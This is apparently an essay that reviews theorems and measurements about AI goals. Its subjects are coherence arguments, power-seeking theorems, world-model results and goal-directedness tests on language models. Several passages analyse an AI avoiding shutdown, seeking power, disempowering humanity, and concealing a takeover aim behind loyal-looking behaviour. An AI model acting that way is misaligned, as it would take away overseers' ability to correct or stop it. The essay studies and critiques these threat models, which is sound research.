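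Shah responded to Thornley's title with a small theorem. Let A(x, y) be the amount the agent would pay to move from world x to world y, and suppose no round trip costs it money overall. If A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, then A(z, x) must be negative, since otherwise going from x to y to z and back to x would cost the agent money. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles like the one with the fruit. Shah had already noted that the theorem assumes complete preferences, because the agent can put a price on every move. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left out an assumption.

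Gaps do have a drawback. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box seems better, because it offers the same odds plus a dollar. But however the coin landed, the agent doesn't regard what is in the right box as worse than what is in the left. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it says an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Thornley's proof assumes transitivity, so his agent probably has to reject that principle. This seems tolerable, since rejecting it just means taking the box with the extra dollar.

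The theorems therefore support a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky's. A capable agent will probably avoid cyclic preferences among the things it cares about, but it needn't be able to rank every outcome on a single scale. Thornley grants that the most powerful agent people could build without understanding it might well come close to maximizing expected utility. He denies that money pumps would push an agent with gaps in its preferences into becoming an expected utility maximizer.

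An agent with a preferential gap between staying on and being shut down could accept either without acting against its preferences, and the coherence argument was supposed to rule out such agents.

### Counting end states

Power-seeking theorems assume that an agent maximizes something and derive what it is likely to do when we don't know what that is. For example, suppose an agent must choose between a left branch that leads to one end state, in which it stays off forever, and a right branch that leads to three other end states. The reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, it goes right with probability 3/4.

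Turner's theorem doesn't need the assumption about a distribution. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner, Smith and colleagues first posted in 2019 and published in 2021, takes any reward function and considers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. With four different rewards there are 24 arrangements, and 18 of them put the highest reward on the right. In the paper, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many rearrangements favor it as oppose it.

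The theorem is about Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves through a finite set of states and its action, perhaps with some chance involved, determines where it goes next. The researchers define the power of a state s as

power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over the reward functions the agent might have.

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the largest total reward obtainable from s onward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to the present step's. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A state from which the agent can reach the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3.

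Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of another's options and possibly more, the first has at least as much power for most reward functions. They also prove that agents that maximize their average reward over the long run tend to avoid ending up in any particular state that they can never leave. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost is just to the player's left, so going left ends the game, while going right keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favor going right, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

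This vindicates part of the informal claim. Avoiding shutdown can be the best means to most ends even if the agent has no survival instinct, and the proof doesn't depend on attributing human feelings to a machine. But the paper notes that the theorem applies to agents that act optimally in a finite world they can observe completely, and even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, although developers usually try to specify good ones. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it does not yet have a formal account of when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

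In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement that agents act optimally. Their result covers any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, along with many other procedures that could be redirected from one outcome to another. Optimality isn't needed in the small case because an agent that always went to the worst of the four end states would also go right in 18 of the 24 arrangements. Dropping the requirement makes the theorem more general, but it also means that the tendency comes from the number of end states on each side and has little to do with intelligence.

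Turner's position became more cautious. In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on. By 2024, he doubted that trained systems usually optimize that reward, as his criticism of the word "reward" shows. If he is right, his theorem is still true but applies to few systems that anyone will build.

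### Dreamland

Thorstad reported in 2026 that most power-seeking theorems still build on the model from Turner's 2021 paper, and he raised three objections to using that model in the argument for AI catastrophe.

He first objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The argument needs to establish that many intelligent agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown becomes relevant later, to explain why people couldn't switch off an AI that was already doing so. The paper's definition of power doesn't help either, because an agent that wants to save the whales will also seek power in that sense.

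His second objection is that the theorem can also imply a tendency toward harmless behavior. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of states, all connected to one another, that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. In the small case, if ten dream states replaced the one off state, the best of the thirteen end states would be in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77 percent.

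Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case developers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the dream states are much alike and treat them as one. He finds the second answer reasonable, but it means we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states, and counting states was also the reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown.

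Defenders could respond that only the first count is fair, because the world outside really does contain more varied possibilities than a dormitory of sheep counters. It may, but those differences matter to an agent only if the agent cares about them. Anyone who divides the world into states has already assumed something about what the agent might want, much as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization depended on which outcomes an observer chose to list.

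The third objection is that facts about rearranged goals tell us little about the agent that exists. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2, so it shuts itself down. If we swapped the 3 with the value of another state, the agent would go to that state instead. Most such swaps produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but the actual agent still shuts itself down. The swaps would be worrying only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad says that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding the options of blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500) increases the number of rearrangements in which he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

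This point is correct but limited, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others. It doesn't show that AI is safe, because developers may be much worse at instilling values than Thorstad's parents were. It does narrow what the theorem contributes, because the theorem is informative about an agent to the extent that the agent's goals are arbitrary, and whether training produces arbitrary goals was already in dispute.

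### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants pessimists the assumption that Thorstad questions. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, and asks which choices she is likely to make. Her desires are about complete ways the world could be, and we have no reason to expect her to prefer any one of these ways to another.

In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to favor either one, even if one is building a factory and the other is switching herself off. For every set of desires that favors the factory by some amount, an equally likely set favors shutdown by the same amount.

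When there are more than two acts, Gallow finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia has three options. One leads to a particular world for certain, and the other two are each a 50–50 gamble between two other worlds. Her values for the five different worlds are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Averaging the values of two worlds makes extreme values less likely, so the certain act is the best option about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for each gamble. For the same reason, the certain act is also the most likely to be the worst.

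Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. She tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to choose acts that leave her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. He says having more choices later is not the same as surviving or gaining resources, though they may coincide in a particular decision. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources will delay the delivery.

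Gallow's result differs from Turner's partly because of what the models leave out. In the small case, shutdown is a single end state, and nothing that happens afterward counts. Gallow's agent has desires about the whole world, and she may care a great deal about how it goes on after she is shut off. For example, an AI that wants a disease cured can prefer a world in which people cure it after switching the AI off.

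Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue, since pursuing something has costs such as time and the risk of failure. Some people had told him that these costs would be far lower for a superintelligence. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says a superintelligence's costs are low is assuming something about its desires. This seems too strong, because intelligence can reduce the time and the risk of failure, and most agents with a deadline would care about both. But an AI could also object to the theft or violence involved, and greater intelligence wouldn't lower that cost.

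Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the bias toward keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. Gallow's result concerns the earlier moment when Sia still has her old desires and is deciding whether to let them change. An AI that thinks ahead would face that decision, so in the cases that worry pessimists, the bias he identifies probably survives the objection.

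Gallow concludes from his theorems that random desires support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. His work undercuts the long list of things that every agent supposedly wants, but keeps a shorter, more abstract list. Even an agent that wants power may want only some of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an agent to a nation-state, which can seek power without wiping out all its competitors because it may place some value on their people.

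### When power is nearly absolute

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives pessimists their best result so far. Earlier theorems made specific assumptions about the world. One by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, for example, divides the world into separate regions and has an agent allocate resources among them. Tarsney assumes only that an agent maximizes expected utility over a finite set of at least three outcomes, that it isn't indifferent among all of them, and that we know nothing else about what it wants. This means that no outcome is favored beforehand and no other pattern of preferences is ruled out.

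He then treats power as a range of available lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the different outcomes. Suppose one position lets an agent choose any lottery that a second position does, and others too. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will also accept a small risk to get there. Extra money or computing power might extend the range in this way by improving an agent's chances at anything it tries. Survival usually counts as power too, because an agent that keeps operating can always do nothing, which leads to roughly the same lottery as being destroyed.

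But most real choices open up some possibilities and close others. For such choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions that give it different kinds of control over four possible outcomes. In the first, it can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

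| Agent | Expected utility if it eliminates one outcome | Expected utility if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the other agent wants a better chance at the one good outcome. No definition of power ranks the two positions in a way that predicts both choices. We can't say which choice is more likely without knowing what kind of goals the agent has, and the theorem was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

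The difficulty disappears when power is absolute. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected utility maximizer would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the results are much more informative about an AI with a good chance of controlling almost everything than about one among rivals it can't overpower, where trying for power is risky and may mean losing other things it wants.

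Tarsney's theorem shows that the informal claim holds for roughly the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Whether such an AI will exist depends on how capable it becomes and on what other agents can do to restrain it, which an analysis of the word "goal" can't settle. Tarsney says explicitly that he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He also doesn't accept that coherence arguments show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and he uses maximization as a standard assumption.

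An agent can have absolute power without making anyone else worse off. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power is at least partly another's loss. Tarsney leaves the question of when seeking power means disempowering others to later work.

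He also leaves open how far the results apply to an agent that is intrinsically averse to seizing power. If we know nothing about an AI, he says, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so the general tendency may remain. But developers do know something about their AIs, because they can train them not to seek power. An agent that refuses to take control would turn down even absolute power, as Carlsmith's honest person turns down a profitable lie.

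### When a failed formalization counts against the concept

Carnot's proof failed, but its conclusion survived. The failure of the coherence argument is fairly similar in one respect, because it leaves the informal concept of a goal intact. Thornley's agent with gaps in its preferences can still plan, persist and get around obstacles, so it wants things in Soares's sense even though no utility function describes it. The failure does defeat the claim that every capable agent must, as a matter of mathematics, fit one exact version of the concept, along with any prediction about shutdown that relied on that version.

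The power-seeking results are harder for pessimists to set aside in this way. Turner attached rewards to states, Gallow attached desires to whole worlds, and Tarsney attached utilities to the outcomes of decision trees. None of these models produces a general drive for power. In all three, the prediction depends on which goals the agent is likely to have and which choices it will face. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds that these arguments also lack a necessary account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. Because the three models start from different assumptions but need the same missing information, the fault probably lies in the informal claim that most goals favor power, rather than in any one model's simplifications. That claim is incomplete until somebody specifies how goals arise and what the agent can do.

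A better theorem would start with a training process and derive which goals it tends to produce, but none of these theorems does that. Researchers have instead proved results about trained agents by asking what an agent must represent about the world to perform well across many tasks.

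## What theorems and measurements say about structure inside capable systems

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. By "architecture" he meant roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. If it does, anyone who watches an AI get past enough obstacles can infer that it is internally a consequentialist. Turner accused pessimists of making this inference without argument. The commenter who distinguished outcome pumps from consequentialists put Garrabrant's question to Yudkowsky in 2021, but Yudkowsky's advice to understand the work before the engines didn't answer it.

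### Giant lookup tables

The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists the next action for every possible sequence of observations. Like Yudkowsky's book of regulations, it could match a planner's behavior without comparing any outcomes. Garrabrant didn't think this settled the question, because the only practical way to fill in the table might be to run an agent. His longer version of the conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. He wanted "architecture" to be broad enough to include evolution, so the fixed routine of a Sphex wasp could count. This breadth makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful, since people who worry about an AI want to know what the AI itself will do next.

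Lookup tables also become too large to store. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token inputs, and a table would need a row for each. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* uses size to test whether a program could be a lookup table. A table whose inputs and outputs make up N different entries takes up at least N log₂ N bits, even with the best possible encoding. Suppose a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) program correctly answers 413 inputs, with no repetition among the inputs and outputs. It can't be a lookup table, because a table with those 826 entries would need slightly more than 8,000 bits.

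Such a program must contain something more compact than a list, but that needn't be an agent. For example, a program can square the last digit of any whole number by extracting the digit and looking up its square in a table of ten entries. A commenter pointed out that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) likens language models to such a mixture. One reader objected that a model can draw on its own earlier internal states as well as the tokens it has written, and that enough shallow circuits together can produce almost any behavior.

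*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes running every program up to a certain length in many environments, discarding those that perform badly, and asking how many of the rest have a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. The environments must be varied, because a program can escape any maze without loops just by following the left-hand wall, which requires none of these structures. The length limit must be high enough to include real agents, since no ten-line program will do very well. So far this is a plan for a theorem, and its proposer would find a disproof equally exciting.

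The conjecture in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth 2022) is about systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. Readers suggested counterexamples, such as a virus that makes people everywhere cough, or a script that breaks into other computers through an unknown flaw. Others replied that immunity would stop the virus and a patch would stop the script, so neither steers robustly. A harder case is a planner that keeps adjusting its plan to one guessed version of the world after another, without storing an overall picture. Given enough time, it should reach the same plan as a planner with a separate world model, but someone inspecting its code might not find any part that was the model.

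### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved something close to one part of Garrabrant's conjecture. They showed that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning that someone who knew what the agent would choose in every situation could work out how the environment responds to its actions.

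The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and that its chance of achieving each goal it is given, of up to n steps, is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it learned, and it doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences.

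Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes sticks, and P is the chance that a push opens it. An observer tells the robot to try the door ten times, closing it after each success, and to bet beforehand on whether it will open at most r times or more than r times. If P is 0.3, there is a 38 percent chance of at most two successes and a 65 percent chance of at most three. A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. An observer who sees the robot switch bets between these two values of r can infer, without watching the door, that P is between roughly 0.26 and 0.35.

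With longer goals, the observer can estimate P more closely. The theorem guarantees an error of no more than

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The error bound is therefore smaller for agents that can handle longer goals and larger for agents that fail more often. If P is 0.3 and the agent always does at least 90 percent as well as possible, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. But Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is best but not how likely each result is.

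They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still reconstruct the environment with a small average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see everything. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof are about the hidden states, and the agent can pursue them by moving at random as long as it makes the right bet at the start. If the goals were about what the agent can observe, even a perfect agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

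The conclusion is also much weaker for an agent with one fixed goal. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a rule that picks one action for each state carries at most 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits of information about the environment. A full model would need a separate set of probabilities for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. A machine that could only make paper clips might therefore need far less information about the world than one that could do whatever people asked.

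### Why a world model is not a goal

These results support the pessimists' claim that skills carry over from one domain to another. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to plan well for any well-defined objective, without further data about that task. An AI with a good enough model of people and institutions would have much of what it needs to manipulate them, even if no one had trained it to.

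In the proof by Richens and colleagues, the observer supplies the goals. They describe how any two of an agent's environment, goal and behavior can help someone work out the third. Their own method reconstructs the environment from the behavior and the goal, so it can't uncover a goal that the observer didn't know about. A loyal assistant and an AI waiting for a chance to take over could make identical choices throughout the test, and the observer would extract the same model of the environment from both.

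The theorem also doesn't distinguish a planner from a lookup table, because it uses only the agent's choices. A large enough table that made the same choices would "contain" the same model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown that a model exists in the agent's behavior, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness itself. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg 2018) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate, from a system's movements, the probability that it is an agent pursuing some reward rather than a mere device. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al. 2022) proposes a causal test. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that turns left to get cheese passes if it would turn right when turning right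 led to the cheese. A falling rock fails because it would fall the same way whatever the consequences.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that Kenton's test gives only a yes or no and requires someone to label first which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. They used Dennett's intentional stance to build a measure that comes in degrees. It measures how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by guessing at random.

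Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based prediction is that the mouse has an 80 percent chance of choosing the cheese's side. Using natural logarithms, the mouse's score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score because its behavior is just as predictable. The maximum rises with the number of choices, so a score of 0.69 would be below the maximum in a longer task.

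The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score if its "goal" can be to take exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. But if a system is steering toward an outcome the researcher hasn't considered, its score may be misleadingly low.

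One of their theorems shows a problem with using the measure to find an AI's ultimate goal. If an intermediate step accounts for the whole connection between a system's choices and a final outcome, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. For example, an AI that raises money only to pay for medical research could appear at least as goal-directed toward money as toward research. So the measure can detect that a system is pursuing something without distinguishing means from ends. This may be enough to detect an AI that gathers resources, but it can't show whether the AI would stop once it had paid for the research.

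### Language models and blocks

Both the mouse's aim and its sense of smell affect its score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures mix willingness with ability in this way. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

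(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and its measuring skill should allow 18 cm. The model gains 2 cm over random choices when its skill should allow a gain of 3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

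The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on four tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate instrument and stack the two tallest |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible |
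| Plan and execute | Build the two towers, although some actions went wrong and random Wikipedia passages appeared |
| Combined | Build the two towers after measuring the blocks |

The researchers estimated what a model could do by testing each skill separately, such as measuring a single block, and then simulating how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Both scored very high on planning and execution. They appeared to fall slightly short of 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building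 towers to order but no better than the other models when they also had to plan them, which lowered their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still worse than its separate skills would have allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on two simpler measures: how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling, and how many measurements it took when its only task was to measure. Some Gemini models were exceptions on these simpler measures. This is fairly good evidence that the tests measure something about the models and not just about each task. But every test used the same toy world, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a robust property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

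They also measured only how hard a model worked toward the goal in its prompt. A model that stops measuring early could be acting on training to keep its answers short. A low score can therefore mean that a model has little drive or that it is pursuing something else. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and pessimists mostly worry about the second.

### Consistent preferences in language models

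In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences in language models that nobody had put in the prompt. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then looked for a utility scale that would predict the choices. A single scale predicted larger models' choices better, and larger models' preferences were less often cyclic. Some of the scales had disturbing implications, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their nationality.

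Critics objected that the method forces models to choose. A model might state no preference if the question allowed it, and its answer may depend on how the question is worded or which option comes first. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, which helps with the effect of order but not with the effect of wording or the forced choice.

The consistency probably isn't an accident, because if a model answered at random, its choices among any three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time. But as with the coherence theorems, consistent choices don't show that a system is trying to bring anything about. A program with no goals that always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and one utility scale would predict its choices perfectly.

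To learn more, researchers would have to check whether a model acts on its stated preferences. A model that says it would rather save one person than another should favor the first when it allocates medicine in a simulated hospital, even if nobody mentions the earlier question. A match would be much stronger evidence of a lasting goal than thousands of consistent answers to a questionnaire.

### Agency and the frame of reference

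David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that nobody can measure a system's agency without choosing a frame of reference. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which events it causes, what counts as a goal for it, and what counts as adapting. Each decision can change the result. For example, a thermostat alone doesn't set its own target temperature, but a system that also includes the person who turns the dial does.

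For a language-model agent, the frame might contain the network alone, the network and the software that runs it in a loop, or both of these and the user. A user's order to stop comes from outside the frame in the first two cases and from inside it in the third. This partly explains why people can watch the same coding agent and disagree about whether it has its own goals. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they suggest studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

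Agency can be real even if it depends on the frame of reference. A train's speed is zero for its passengers and 100 miles per hour for someone on the platform, but everyone agrees about whether two trains collide. Similarly, observers who draw the boundary of an AI in different places will still agree about whether a computer kept running after somebody pressed the off switch. Pessimists can avoid this objection by predicting events of that kind. To rely on a claim such as "the AI is highly agentic", they need to specify the frame.

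### Whether the measures agree

If several independent measures ranked systems in the same order, that would be some evidence that the word "goal" refers to a single structure, much as the agreement among Regnault's air thermometers supported the concept of temperature. Researchers have mostly applied these measures to different systems, so there is little direct evidence on whether the rankings agree. But the measures can disagree even in a very simple case.

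Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell and reaches the cheese 60 percent of the time, which is the best it can do. Another has a perfect sense of smell but is easily distracted, and reaches the cheese 80 percent of the time.

| Mouse | MacDermott and colleagues' score | Everitt and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of smell, full effort | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Perfect sense of smell, easily distracted | 0.19 | 0.6 |

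The distracted mouse is more goal-directed on one measure, because an observer has more reason to expect it to get the cheese, and less goal-directed on the other, because the other mouse makes fuller use of its abilities. Neither measure is wrong, and they could also rank AI models differently. A weak model that uses its abilities fully may be harmless now but become dangerous when developers make it more capable, while a powerful model that usually uses little of its ability could already be dangerous.

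Consistency is also a separate property. The alphabetical program has perfectly consistent preferences but would score close to zero on MacDermott's measure for most outcomes people care about. The "Hot Mess" experiments measured yet another property, how much a model's errors vary between attempts.

Newer work has mostly added to the list of properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests and criteria, divides goal-directed behavior into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. One test it describes, by Chiappetta and Mahari, takes its idea of intention from American case law and philosophy, and divides intentionality into purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. A system gets the lowest score for purpose if it has no representation of a goal and only reacts. Yet the test assesses purpose by whether the system keeps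 to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it, and a large enough lookup table could do that too.

The measures therefore don't yet support the idea that one structure lies behind the informal word. They fit at least as well with Dung's view that agency has several dimensions that can vary separately. The agreement that Everitt and colleagues found concerns only how hard a model works on an assigned task, not whether it has aims of its own.

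MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to a network's internal states as well as its behavior. The most convincing result would be an internal variable that researchers could change to redirect an agent across many unrelated tasks. If the same change also affected how the agent responded to an order to stop, pessimists would have direct evidence that persistence and resistance to correction share a mechanism.

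## When a demand for definitions or predictions is unfair

Researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure goal-directedness, so pessimists can't settle the dispute by citing an accepted standard. Many pessimists reply that critics shouldn't ask for one, because people get by without exact definitions almost everywhere else. Critics also ask which correct predictions the pessimists' theory has produced, and Yudkowsky has answered that a sound theory may have produced few.

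### Isolated demands for rigor

The usual name for the pessimists' complaint, an "isolated demand for rigor," comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). A critic makes such a demand by holding one claim to a strict standard while waiving that standard for comparable claims.

Alexander imagines a Science Czar who reviews research on the minimum wage. Some economists find a benefit that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. The Czar asks for less than 1 percent, and they reach that after another five years of work. He then asks for a randomized trial, so every government in the world splits its country in half for a decade to run one. The trial also finds a benefit, but the Czar worries that other teams ran similar trials and never published them. All of these objections are reasonable. Then somebody reports a slight,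 statistically insignificant trend in the other direction at six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar announces that the minimum wage is bad and the debate is over.

The Czar's fault is inconsistency, which his first three objections alone could not have shown. Alexander doesn't object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who he thinks finds everything insufficiently rigorous. Alexander's test is whether critics would apply the same objection to claims they like. Even when a charge of inconsistency is fair, it doesn't make the original claim any stronger, and the economists' first study was weak evidence whatever the Czar's motives.

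Applied to AI, the pessimists' complaint runs as follows.

1. Critics accept vague terms in forecasting, medicine and politics.
2. The terms in arguments about AI are no vaguer.
3. So critics who reject those arguments for vagueness are applying a special standard.

The first premise is largely true. Alexander points out that people use the crime rate without proof that it measures one thing, even though it combines arson, property damage and theft, which can rise for different reasons. In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky noted that the best political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions, often without a clearly stated theory.

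But fields that use vague terms successfully usually add something exact. A forecasting tournament that asks about a "war" has to specify what will count as one. Doctors can't define pain precisely, but they can compare the ratings of patients who took a drug with those of patients who took a placebo. Politics has fewer such checks, which makes it a worse model for how to use vague terms. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay from January 2026, describes how politicians in the author's city argue over railways. Supporters and opponents each produce a budget, and they get the answer they want by adjusting assumptions such as how many drivers will switch to the train.

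Whether the second premise is true depends on how people use the word "goal." It is no vaguer than "pain" when it describes a coding agent working on a bug, but it is much less clear when it refers to a lasting aim inside a system that nobody has built. An economist who isn't sure whether to call a downturn a recession can at least compare it with dozens of earlier ones.

The conclusion also holds only if vagueness is the critics' real objection, and often it isn't. Grace, for example, suspects equivocation, which would invalidate an argument in medicine too. Turner comes closer to simply demanding definitions in *Dreams of AI alignment*, where he mocks people who worry about "goal-directed optimizers" without being sure what those are. But he also tells readers to check his own ideas, if they have time, rather than trust them, so it is hard to accuse him of a double standard.

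### The charge in practice

In 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explicitly accused a critic of Yudkowsky of making this kind of unfair demand. Yudkowsky had said that he and the heads of two AI companies had good track records because some of their general predictions had come true. The critic objected that "track record" should refer only to things like scored forecasts on the website Metaculus. According to Bensinger, the critic then shared a post that used equally general predictions to argue that Yudkowsky's track record was bad. If that account is accurate, the accusation was fair. But a consistent standard would either exclude general predictions or count Yudkowsky's failed ones along with his successes.

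In another exchange that year, a reader asked whether a book-length report had been formally reviewed before publication. The reader admitted that this was an isolated demand for rigor, since few similar organizations had a formal review process, but thought a report of that scope deserved a review anyway. This seems right, because holding a claim to a different standard is unfair only if there is no relevant difference between it and other claims, and its importance can be a relevant difference.

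In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen made a different demand, challenging Yudkowsky and others who share his concerns to produce a mathematical model of the risk. One reply was that nobody dismisses the danger of nuclear war just because there is no equation for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb. This is a good answer about the political part of the forecast but a weaker one about the technical part, because physicists have equations for what a bomb would do.

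*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* drew a similar accusation, though not under that name. The essay says that existential risk from AI is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A reader answered that peer review, which skeptics often say arguments about AI lack, has little evidence behind it either, since many published results have held up poorly in replication. The author replied that peer review only removes the worst papers and that the real test is the criticism and replication that follow. The author also refuses to rely on any single study, in any field, so this strict standard doesn't seem to be reserved for arguments about AI risk.

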